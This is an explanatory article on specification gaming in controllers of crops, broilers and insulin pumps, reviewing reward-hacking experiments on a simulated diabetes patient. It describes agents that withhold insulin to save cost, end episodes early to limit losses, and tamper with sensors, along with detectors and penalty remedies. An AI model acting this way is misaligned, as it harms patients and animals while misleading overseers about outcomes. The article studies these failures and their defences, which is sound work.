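# Specification gaming when AI systems control living biological systems

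## How automatic controllers run crops, animals and patients

In artificial intelligence research, specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Most familiar cases come from video games and simulated robots, where nothing gets hurt. But programs also heat and light greenhouse crops, ventilate and feed farm animals, and dose patients with insulin, and people judge these programs by a few numbers, such as profit, yield, air temperature or a glucose reading. A plant or an animal can be doing badly while these numbers look fine. Whether controllers score well at the organism's expense depends a good deal on what they measure and what their builders have them optimise.

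### One turn of the loop

Here, a controller is a program that reads sensors and sets actuators, devices such as heaters, fans, feeders or pumps. It runs in a closed loop when it chooses each action from measurements of the organism or its surroundings, without a person deciding. In each cycle, it takes measurements, estimates what the sensors do not show, chooses an action and carries it out.

Greenhouse sensors measure air temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, along with the weather outside. The state of the plants is harder to measure. *Differentiable Physics-based Greenhouse Simulation* (2022) gives the example of leaf canopy temperature, which a model has to estimate if the greenhouse has no sensor for it. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026), van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues use GreenLight, a tomato greenhouse model that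 tracks 27 quantities. Every five minutes their controller picks six settings (boiler heat, lamps, carbon dioxide injection, vents and two kinds of screen), and no setting may change by more than a tenth of its maximum at a time.

That controller has run only in simulation. Real greenhouses often have another layer between the algorithm and the equipment. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* and *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* describe two competitions organised by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. The teams' algorithms chose setpoints, such as the air temperature at which ventilation starts or the time between irrigation turns, and a separate process computer operated the equipment to match. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, on a later contest, describes autonomous control as proven in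 experiments and coming within reach of commercial practice.

Daniel, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Evaluation of an Advanced Ventilation-Control Algorithm to Optimise Microclimate*, studied a commercial poultry house in South Korea that holds 30,000 broilers (chickens raised for meat). Sensors at four points, 70 centimetres above the floor, measure temperature and humidity, and the average of their readings represents the whole house. Every ten seconds, the existing controller compares the average temperature with values the operator has entered for the birds' age. It then selects one of six fan stages, which range from two fans switching on and off to all fourteen running continuously.

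Daniel and colleagues replaced this with a heat calculation that treats the birds only as a source of heat. Their algorithm estimates how much heat the birds give off from their expected weight at their age. It then adds the heat that crosses the walls and the heat that must be removed to bring the air to its set temperature, and calculates how much outside air is needed to carry the total away.

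Automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes connects a glucose sensor under the skin to a control algorithm and a pump. Current systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and aim for a target somewhere between 87 and 180 mg/dL, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026). Most still rely on the wearer to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. They need the forecast because the sensor readings and the insulin's effect are both delayed, so each dose has to suit a future glucose level. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind the blood, and insulin from a pump takes 10 to 15 minutes to begin working and one to two hours to peak, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues,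 2026).

### Three ways of deciding

Fixed-rule control maps readings to actions using rules that people wrote beforehand. The fan stages are one example. *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System* gives another, a temperature schedule that falls from 33–36 °C for chicks in their first two days to 18 °C for birds older than 35 days. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a common related method, computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Neither method searches for a better score, and only the person who tunes the numbers does any optimising.

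Model predictive control (MPC) searches for the best sequence of actions over a short horizon. At each step it uses a model to forecast the results of many possible sequences, picks the one with the best predicted score, carries out only its first action, and starts again from the next measurement. It can treat a limit as a constraint, rejecting any sequence that it predicts would break the limit, however profitable. Its forecasts are only as good as its model, and the horizon is often short. Van Laatum and colleagues could only use a one-hour horizon with their 27-state model, whereas a tomato takes 40 to 60 days to develop.

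Reinforcement learning (RL) does the search in advance. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that increases the reward. Van Laatum and colleagues trained theirs for four million five-minute steps, or about 38 years of greenhouse time, so the training had to happen in a simulator. Because the method discounts later rewards, training accounted for consequences only about 16 hours ahead. RL also does not enforce limits by itself. Designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the climate leaves its permitted range, but a large enough profit can outweigh a penalty, which it could not do with a constraint. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) identifies the harm that broken climate limits could do to crops as a major barrier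 to using RL in practice.

### Objectives, proxies and gaming

The objective is the quantity that the controller, or the team building it, has the task of making as large or as small as possible. Van Laatum and colleagues write theirs out in full. For each five-minute step it is, in words:

reward = (price × fruit gained) − (cost of carbon dioxide, heat and electricity) − (penalty for air outside its set ranges)

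The last term, a penalty on temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people want. Poor air encourages crop disease, which cuts yield, but the model does not include disease, so the penalty stands in for it. The team scaled the penalty to roughly the same size as the profit so that neither would dominate the other.

Objectives for animals are similar. Demmers, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Control of Broiler Chicken and Pig Growth*, controlled the feed of real broilers and pigs by minimising a weighted sum of the gap between actual weight and a planned growth curve, the amount of feed, and the change in feed from one day to the next. The last term was included to spare the birds stress, so it is also a proxy, though a rather distant one for stress itself.

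Proxies caused trouble long before AI. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, retell the case of colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents began breeding rats. They call the general pattern proxy failure, and argue that pressure towards it arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal. Blind selection is enough to cause it, even if no one intends to cheat. Failure is not certain, since other forces may keep the proxy tied to the goal. For example, a farm that poisons its own crop goes out of business.

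In AI, this takes the form of specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the company DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

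When a learning system does this, researchers call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the term formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy score of a policy π and J₂(π) its true value. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. They prove that if every policy is available, including those that act partly at random, every pair is hackable unless one of the two scores never varies or both rank all policies alike. This result establishes only that such a switch exists. Evidence from cases is needed to tell how often a controller with a fixed range of actions will find one under ordinary conditions.

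### What changes when the system is alive

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case of reward hacking, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Anyone watching the screen could see what was wrong, but such failures are seldom as easy to see in living organisms.

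Harm from a controller's decisions appears late. Greenhouse air responds within minutes but the crop takes weeks, so a controller that plans one hour or sixteen hours ahead receives its reward long before the plant has fully responded. Effects are also delayed in broilers. Slower growth early in life reduces lameness later, as Demmers and colleagues note, so a feeding policy that looks excellent in the second week may no longer look excellent in the sixth.

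Organisms also compensate for harm. A bleeding patient's blood pressure may stay normal until more than 30% of the blood volume has gone, according to a review of haemorrhagic shock cited in *Cardiovascular reserve as an integrative physiological construct*. *Wearable Sensors Incorporating Compensatory Reserve Measurement for Advancing Physiological Monitoring* describes the body's capacity to compensate as a finite reserve, with shock setting in once it runs out. This matters for gaming because a controller scored on blood pressure alone would not be penalised for using up the reserve. The proxy would follow the goal closely and then suddenly stop doing so. This evidence is about blood loss in people and does not show how far tomatoes or chickens behave in the same way.

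The size of that reserve varies from person to person, and animals vary too. *Industry 4.0 and Precision Livestock Farming (PLF)* (Morrone, Dimauro and colleagues, 2022), a review of automatic monitoring on farms, describes them as complex, individually distinct and changing over time. But barn controllers mostly work on averages. Demmers and colleagues controlled the mean weight of 262 birds in a room, and a mean can be on target while a few birds hardly eat.

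Controllers leave most of an organism's state unmeasured. Demmers and colleagues criticize barn climate controllers for traditionally relying on temperature alone and ignoring the animals' own responses. In the Korean trial, deaths and culls between day 20 and day 29 were about 16.5% lower under the new algorithm than in the identical building next door. From day 31 they rose, which Daniel and colleagues traced to a respiratory disease in parts of the house. The algorithm regulated only temperature, so it could not detect the disease. The study's summary reports the 16.5% figure, which excludes the outbreak. The trial compared only one building with one other, and although the new algorithm ran its fans for about half as many hours, the study did not test whether this contributed to the infection. It therefore does not show that the controller caused the outbreak.

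### Sorting the failures

A hidden biological cost is harm that both the objective and the sensors miss. It can have several origins, which call for different remedies. When a controller's record looks good but the organism has been harmed, four questions, asked in this order, sort most cases by origin.

1. Was a reading wrong whatever the controller did? If so, there is a sensor fault.
2. Did the strategy score well only because a simulator was wrong about the organism? Then it is a simulator exploit.
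3. Is the harm missing from both the objective and the constraints? That makes it an omitted cost.
4. Is the harm in the objective, but at a price too low to change the action? The fault is then wrong weighting.

The following examples are invented. In a sensor fault, dust settles on a thermometer in a broiler house and the reading drifts three degrees low, so the fans slow down and the birds overheat. In a simulator exploit, a policy is trained in a tomato simulator that omits the damage constant light does to leaves, so it leaves the lamps on all night and the first real crop turns yellow. An omitted cost occurs when a feeding program scored only on weight gained per kilogram of feed produces heavy birds that cannot walk properly, because the score does not include leg health. An insulin controller has the wrong weighting if its designers penalized an hour of low glucose the same as an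 hour of high glucose, though the low hour is far more dangerous. The controller then allows lows at night to avoid highs after dinner.

The last two categories correspond roughly to two classes of error in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). These are misweighting, where the proxy and the true reward contain the same things in different proportions, and errors of scope, where the proxy covers only part of what the true reward covers. The paper's third class, measuring the wrong thing for the right concept, counts here as an omitted cost because the harm comes from what the substitute misses.

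An omitted harm or a wrong weighting counts as gaming when the search for a higher score led to the harmful action and the people who set the objective did not want that trade-off. If they knew about the lameness and accepted it, the controller did what they intended. Omitting a harm from the objective is not enough either. Nothing suggests that the Korean algorithm scored better because birds fell ill, so the outbreak does not count as gaming.

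Exploiting a simulator also counts as specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues separate programs that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a flawed environment, since in the second case the objective itself may be sound. Krakovna and colleagues include both because they treat the training environment as part of how designers specify a task. Their definition suits living systems better, because a wrong assumption about a plant does the same damage whether the designer put it in the reward or in the simulator. The policy can harm an organism only when somebody uses it outside the simulator.

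A sensor fault alone is not gaming. The dusty thermometer would have misled a fixed rule, an RL policy or a farmer working the fans by hand, and nothing selected the fans' behaviour for exploiting the error. Once the sensor is clean, the same controller with the same objective runs the fans correctly. More optimisation also doesn't help a controller exploit this kind of fault, whereas with gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. A false reading counts as gaming if the controller's own actions produce it. A policy that learned to send cool air over the thermometer and leave the birds hot would be tampering with its sensor, which Skalse and colleagues class as a special case of reward hacking.

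There are three views of what goes wrong in practice. The first is that the controller games its score. If the score leaves out part of an organism's health, the harder the controller optimises the score, the more of that health it sacrifices. The second is that the failures are ordinary control faults, caused by bad sensors, long delays and poor models, which engineers already know how to find and correct. The third is that the controller merely carried out a trade-off between profit and health that its owner had already chosen.

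## The case that optimisers game their scores: experiments on simulated patients

The strongest case for the first view comes from researchers who study reward hacking. In its full form, the view holds that an optimiser will find any gap between the score and the organism's health, and that a stronger optimiser will find it sooner. Nobody can write down everything that matters about a patient, so designers settle for a measure that tracks health under the kind of treatment they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) similarly describes proxies as rewards that fit the goal under an imagined range of behaviour. But an optimiser can go outside that range. It tries many ways of acting and keeps whichever scores highest, which may be one for which nobody has compared the measure with health. Laidlaw and colleagues think that adding constraints does not avoid the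 problem, because somebody then has to get the constraints right.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for almost any proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy score but makes the true outcome worse. On the strong view, training will actually lead to such a change, and only experiments can test that prediction. Several groups have run these experiments for the human body, using the same simulator of type 1 diabetes.

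### The simulated patient

The simulator, UVA/Padova, models how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver and how injected insulin lowers blood glucose. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and an open-source version includes 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the set-up that the later work on reward hacking extends.

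Thirteen numbers describe the patient's state at any moment, but the learning controller, called the agent, has no direct access to them. It receives a noisy glucose reading every five minutes and chooses the next insulin dose using the last four hours of readings and doses, 48 of each. The dose can range from zero to roughly what the patient would normally take for a meal. The agent's input doesn't include meals, which vary in number, size and timing, so it has to infer them from the rise in glucose.

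Fox and colleagues reward the agent with the negative of a risk score that Magni and colleagues proposed in 2007. For a glucose value b in mg/dL, with ln the natural logarithm, the score is:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.35506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

(Fox and colleagues print the inner bracket in another place, which would make a glucose of 70 safer than one of 140. The version here matches the curve they describe.) Worked through at a low, a normal and a high value, it gives:

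| Glucose (mg/dL) | ln b | (ln b)^0.8353 | Square bracket | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.248 | 3.348 | −1.494 | 22.3 |
| 140 | 4.942 | 3.798 | 0.017 | 0.0 |
| 280 | 5.635 | 4.238 | 1.494 | 22.3 |

Fox and colleagues give the risk at 70 and 280 mg/dL as 25, a little more than their constants yield. By either figure, a fall of 70 from the normal value carries the same risk as a rise of 140. Readings of 50 and 400 mg/dL both score about 50. The asymmetry is deliberate, because too much insulin can quickly cause coma or death, whereas too little causes damage over years.

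In the reward-hacking experiments, Magni's score stands for the patient's true health, though it is itself a proxy. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses a risk index by Kovatchev, calculated as 10 × [1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]², where b is blood glucose in mg/dL. Magni's score treats readings of 70 and 280 mg/dL as equally bad, but Kovatchev's index is 7.8 at 70 and 29.3 at 280, nearly four times as high. Both scores rise steeply at the extremes, so the choice between them matters little when a controller fails badly, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two decent controllers.

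### An agent paid to save insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues hid the health score from the agent and trained it on a reward that prioritises saving money on insulin, which is the only thing the agent controls. Withholding a unit saves money immediately. The patient's glucose then rises over the following hours, as the patient eats and the liver releases sugar, but this barely reduces the agent's reward, so it is an omitted cost in the terms used earlier. The agent faces the same choice every five minutes, and if it keeps withholding insulin, the patient's glucose ends up far above the healthy range.

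The proxy has some statistical basis. Laidlaw and colleagues measured both insulin spending and risk to the patient, and found that the two are correlated under an ordinary controller. This is probably because an ordinary controller gives the most insulin when glucose is high, so spending is highest when the patient is unhealthy. The correlation depends on how the controller doses, and it fails if a new controller stops giving insulin, because the patient is then in danger while spending is low.

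The cost-saving agent accumulated about eight times as much risk as the base policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to imitate a conventional PID insulin controller. Over five training runs, the agent's median true reward was −599.0 (in thousands), against −72.6 for the base policy. An agent trained directly on the health score reached −43.4, so there was room to improve on the conventional controller.

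### Stronger agents and sudden drops

The classic evidence for the claim that stronger optimisers do worse comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments, including the diabetes simulator, and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the fineness of the available actions, the noise in the observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

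In some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a certain point. In the best-known example, a traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a motorway, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped on the ramp. This raised the average because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stopped car never got anywhere. If insulin controllers behaved like this, a successful trial of one version would be poor evidence about a more capable successor with the same objective.

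A monitor cannot measure the true reward, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies from their behaviour. Their detectors compare an unfamiliar policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. The best detector varied by task.

Comparing actions can miss harm in a body, because small errors add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show a glucose policy whose doses were similar to the base policy's but slightly smaller overall, so a dose-by-dose check would have found little wrong. Over time, the smaller doses took the patient's typical glucose far outside the healthy range.

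### Staying near a policy known to be safe

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking, and their remedy for it, on the base policy. They standardise the proxy and true rewards over the situations and actions that arise under that policy, subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The average product of the two standardised rewards is their correlation, r. A reward counts as a proxy only if r is above zero, which excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

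This is narrower than Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the comparison is always with one particular policy. In practice, it means that the patient would have been better off with the old controller.

The remedy is to pursue the proxy while penalising departures from the situations the base policy normally produces. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the departure with a quantity called the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each situation and action, divide the share of time the new policy spends there by the share the base policy spends there. Average these ratios over the new policy's own time, and subtract one. The theorem behind the method is, in words:

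true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. If the proxy is perfect (r = 1), the penalty vanishes and the agent can optimise freely. The weaker the correlation, the larger the proxy gain a given departure from the base policy needs before it counts as an improvement.

In a made-up example that ignores actions, the base policy leaves glucose high 5% of the time. A new policy that leaves it high 10% of the time has a χ² of 0.05, whose square root is 0.23. At 50% of the time, χ² is 4.26 and the root is 2.06. Spending five times as long in the high state therefore brings nine times the penalty. The agent incurs only a small penalty for modest changes, but a large one for spending much of its time in a region the base policy seldom visited.

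The theorem covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits. The correlation gives no information about a glucose level that the conventional controller never produced.

On the simulated patient, the median results were:

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Insulin-cost reward alone | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Cost reward, keeping actions close to the base policy's | −74.8 |
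| Cost reward, keeping situations and actions close | −47.6 |
| Health score itself | −43.4 |

Keeping only the agent's actions close to those of the base policy prevented the disaster but did not improve on that policy. Keeping the resulting situations close as well recovered about 86% of the gain that training on the health score itself would have brought, even though the agent still optimised for insulin cost.

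That last result depends on setting the strength of the penalty well. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths for this version, and three produced agents that beat the base policy. The weakest penalty gave −164.0 and the strongest −113.3. Under the definition, the agent with the strongest penalty counts as a reward hacker because it scored below the base policy, but an agent held that tightly to a safe policy was probably training badly rather than exploiting anything.

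Another of their environments is a toy garden in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the simplest form of sensor tampering, the robot can stand in the sprinkler, where it perceives every tomato as watered and collects the proxy reward while the plants get no water. Unrestrained agents scored 2.35 on the true reward, compared with 5.86 for the base policy and 9.17 for agents under the new penalty. The garden is a grid that doesn't model plant physiology, so these results are evidence about the method but not about crops.

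### Two attempts to improve the remedy

Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer with a real proxy problem would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and try to do without. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as it can under the worst of them. With P for the agent's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the base policy averages zero with a standard deviation of one, the agent maximises:

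r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

This looks much like the earlier objective, but the designer can choose r by the worst-case score alone. For the glucose task, this gave r = 0.9. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case scores than the earlier method across their environments, but they describe their agents only as competitive on the true reward. The new method therefore guards better against poor results on health measures that somebody might have meant, but it does not clearly make the simulated patient healthier by the measure actually in use.

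Both methods also use a second neural network to estimate how far the agent has strayed from the base policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, so in some environments agents still reached situations the base policy never visited. In the glucose task, the network detected no such situations. There may have been none, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have missed rare ones. Even a rare miss matters because a single episode of severely low blood sugar can kill a patient.

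Another approach is to correct the proxy reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the flawed reward and run it alongside a safe reference policy. A judge then says which of two runs is better, and the method learns a correction to add to the reward. When the flawed reward ranks a pair wrongly, the training favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better one's, on the assumption that most loopholes come from rewards that are too high somewhere. The cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

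This method matched or beat the alternatives on Pan and colleagues' benchmark tasks and needed substantially fewer comparisons. It also does not require a reference policy that performs well. However, the judge in these experiments was a formula that used the true reward, with random errors added. A doctor comparing two weeks of glucose readings, by contrast, can object only to harm that shows up in the readings.

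### Did the experimenters plant the failure?

The main objection to these results is that the experimenters chose the wrong proxy on purpose. A manufacturer is unlikely to build an insulin pump whose first aim is to save insulin, and real devices pursue glucose targets. Laidlaw and colleagues also say they tuned the training settings so that the agent would optimise the proxy properly and hacking would occur if nothing prevented it. The figure of −599.0 therefore shows how bad hacking can get when researchers set out to produce it, but it can't be used to estimate how often a sensible team would encounter the problem.

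The reply is partly right, because nobody can test a remedy without a failure to apply it to. Its other point is that the insulin-cost reward passed a check a designer might make, since it tracked health under ordinary treatment. This is less persuasive, because designers don't choose proxies by correlation alone. Anyone who knows what insulin is for can predict what happens to a patient when the controller cuts back on it to save money.

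Loopholes also turned up in rewards that their designers meant seriously. Fox and colleagues used the health score itself as the reward and still found a dangerous incentive. The reward is the negative of the risk, so each further step can only lose points. The simulation stops when glucose reaches an extreme value, and the losses stop with it. An agent that has not yet learned to control glucose, and holds its patient's level at 400 mg/dL, loses about 50 points every five minutes. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per step, its long-run loss is about 5,000 points. The agent loses fewer points if it quickly drives the patient's glucose to an extreme that ends the simulation.

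To remove the advantage, Fox and colleagues subtract 100,000 points whenever glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. When they later adapt a trained agent to a new patient, they replace this penalty with a bonus of 100 points for every step, so that continuing raises the score. By the formula above, it does so as long as glucose stays between about 33 and 620 mg/dL.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses simulated diabetes, takes a similar precaution. Its final penalty grows with the time remaining, to make ending early "strictly worse". Its reward also includes a bonus for good glucose that the agent receives only if it takes no action, and a separate penalty for inaction when glucose is clearly high. The inaction penalty looks like a patch for behaviour the bonus would otherwise encourage. Large penalties can have other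 purposes, though. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* deducts 15,000 points for a predicted glucose of 39 mg/dL or less, with the stated purpose of making the agent cautious with insulin.

So a well-meant objective, built from a recognised medical score, can reward killing the patient. This supports the claim that gaps are hard to avoid. But Fox and colleagues present the penalty as a precaution. They saw the problem in the formula and fixed it with one extra term, which is roughly what defenders of ordinary engineering would expect. With the penalty in place, their agent was much safer than the baseline controllers, at least in the simulator. Over 2.1 million simulated hours on the 30 patients, it cut the median risk from 8.34 to 4.24 and the total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6.

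### When the agent cannot see its own doses

Some harmful behaviour that looks like gaming has a different cause. In *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023) noted that the simulator has no recognised reward function and wrote their own. It gives 10 points per step for glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL, subtracts 1 point when glucose is outside that range and moving the wrong way, and subtracts 100 when glucose drops below 70 or exceeds 200, which also ends the run. It also penalises large doses.

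During training, an agent that saw only the current glucose reading tended to overdose. It brought high glucose down quickly, as the reward encouraged it to, and the insulin still in the body then pushed the patient into a low that ended the run. The agent had no information about the insulin it had already given, so it could not connect the low with the earlier doses. This was not hacking of the penalty for high glucose, because the reward already penalised the low a hundred times as heavily as a step of high glucose.

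Basu and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and added one number to the agent's inputs, an estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses. None of the new agent's ten test runs ended in low blood sugar, as one would expect if the original problem was a control fault. The evidence comes from one virtual adult with noise-free readings and six possible doses, so it establishes the mechanism but shows little about how often it occurs.

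Another finding from the same experiment supports the first view. A third agent, which had a memory of its last 15 doses, reached about the same total score as the improved agent but often overdosed after meals and ended runs in low glucose. The score's weighting is at fault here, because ten steps in the target band earn back the 100-point penalty, so a policy can offset a low that would be an emergency in a person.

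### Language models and bodily balance

Most of this work concerns small networks trained for one task. General-purpose language models could also overshoot a target even when the reward is correct. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with simple simulated tasks. In some of them, the model must keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with temperature or glucose. At each step the model receives the current values and its reward as text. The reward falls when a quantity is too high or too low.

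*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same tests, examines whether the old worry about runaway maximisers still applies to language models. In some runs it did. The models typically started well but then, with plenty of room left in their context windows, made errors that followed patterns and were not random: they began to increase a single quantity without limit or to neglect one target in favour of another.

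These tasks are far simpler than the diabetes simulator, with bare numbers instead of a simulated physiology, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to current models. The result is also not specification gaming, because the models lost reward as the quantity overshot and were shown the falling reward at every step, so making the score match health exactly would not have stopped them.

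## The case that this is ordinary control engineering: automated insulin delivery

The insulin systems that people wear have a much narrower task than the simulated agents in these experiments. A commercial controller works towards one glucose target, set by its maker and user. It can only raise or lower the amount of insulin a pump gives, and it cannot take any back. It is not rewarded for saving insulin, and it cannot tamper with the sensor. Engineers can argue that this leaves it almost nothing to game. The boat in the racing game could collect points in ways that had nothing to do with racing, but the only way to hold a person's glucose near 110 mg/dL with a pump is to give roughly the right amount of insulin at roughly the right time.

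Hard limits on the dose strengthen the argument because they are constraints rather than penalties. Many of these algorithms also do little searching. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, for example, uses PID control with an adjustment for insulin already given.

On this view, the remaining problems are known faults with known remedies. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, a paper on open-source insulin delivery, performance depends on continuous and accurate sensor data, a stable connection to the pump, and an intact infusion site. Each fails occasionally, and a better optimiser would neither cause nor exploit these failures.

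### From a glucose reading to a dose

An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and single larger doses, called boluses, usually for meals. In most current systems, the algorithm adjusts the basal flow, and the wearer sets the meal bolus by entering carbohydrates.

After each sensor reading, the controller forecasts the user's glucose. One such controller is Loop, an iPhone app that Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and others in the open-source diabetes community developed in 2015. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* explains that Loop bases its forecast on the insulin already delivered, the carbohydrate the user has entered, the recent trend in glucose, and a correction for how far recent forecasts missed. If the forecast is above target, Loop temporarily raises the pump's basal flow, and if it is below, Loop reduces the flow.

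The arithmetic for a meal is simple enough to do by hand. Take an invented patient who uses 40 units of insulin a day. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement from Italian diabetes societies, includes some rules of thumb for setting up a pump. Dividing 400 by the daily dose gives the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers, here 10. Dividing 1,700 by the daily dose gives the fall in glucose from one unit, here 42.5 mg/dL. The patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, has a glucose of 205 and a target of 120, and still has one unit active from an earlier dose:

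dose = 60/10 + (205 − 120)/42.5 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units

The subtraction at the end prevents stacking, in which doses that are each reasonable add up to a dangerous total. Basu and colleagues' simulated agent overdosed its patient because it didn't have the number being subtracted.

Systems estimate the remaining insulin from a setting called active insulin time. If we assume for simplicity that insulin wears off at a constant rate, then two hours after a 6-unit dose, a system set to five hours counts 3.6 units as still active, and a system set to two hours counts none. Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's pumps, fixes the setting at five hours. The 780G lets users change it, and *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)*, a trial protocol, recommended two hours to get tight control in pregnancy. The two-hour setting is a way to make the algorithm dose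 more aggressively rather than a realistic estimate of how long insulin lasts, since pumped insulin may be only just past its peak at two hours.

Pumps also have a maximum bolus. The 780G has a "safe meal bolus" feature that reduces the dose calculated from the carbohydrate entry when the algorithm predicts a raised risk of low glucose. Users cannot switch it off.

Other limits stop insulin delivery. Basal-IQ, a simpler Tandem system, suspends basal insulin when it forecasts a glucose of 80 mg/dL or lower within 30 minutes, or when the sensor already reads 70 mg/dL or lower. Insulin already under the skin keeps acting after the pump stops, so suspension can prevent low glucose but works too slowly to treat it.

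If the signal drops out, the pump returns to preprogrammed basal rates. These rates easily go out of date while the automation is working, because nobody is using them. For the 780G in pregnancy, *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* advises checking them every three to four weeks against what the algorithm has been delivering. If the infusion set fails, the patient needs to inject insulin with a pen, because extra insulin sent through the same tube may not arrive.

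### What the trials found

Trials of these systems mostly use three measures. Time in range is the share of time that sensor glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, or between 63 and 140 in pregnancy. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. A severe low is an episode of low glucose in which the person needs someone else's help.

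The most recent of the main trials, AIDING, took place in American hospitals. Adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes who were outside intensive care received either an Omnipod 5 system or injections, and both groups wore sensors. Time in range was 67.7% with automation and 40.8% with injections, according to ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026). The two groups had similar numbers of low-glucose events. Some of the difference in time in range may come from expert attention, because the study team set the insulin regimens for the automated group, while the patients' usual doctors and hospital diabetes consultants set them for the injection group.

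RADIANT, published in February 2026 as *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults*, tested the same kind of tubeless system at home. Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues randomised 188 people aged 4 to 70 whose type 1 diabetes was poorly controlled on injections. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 7.2% with automated delivery and from 8.1% to 8.0% with injections. No one in either group had severely low blood sugar. The automated group reported 39 adverse events and the injection group three, though the automated group was twice the size.

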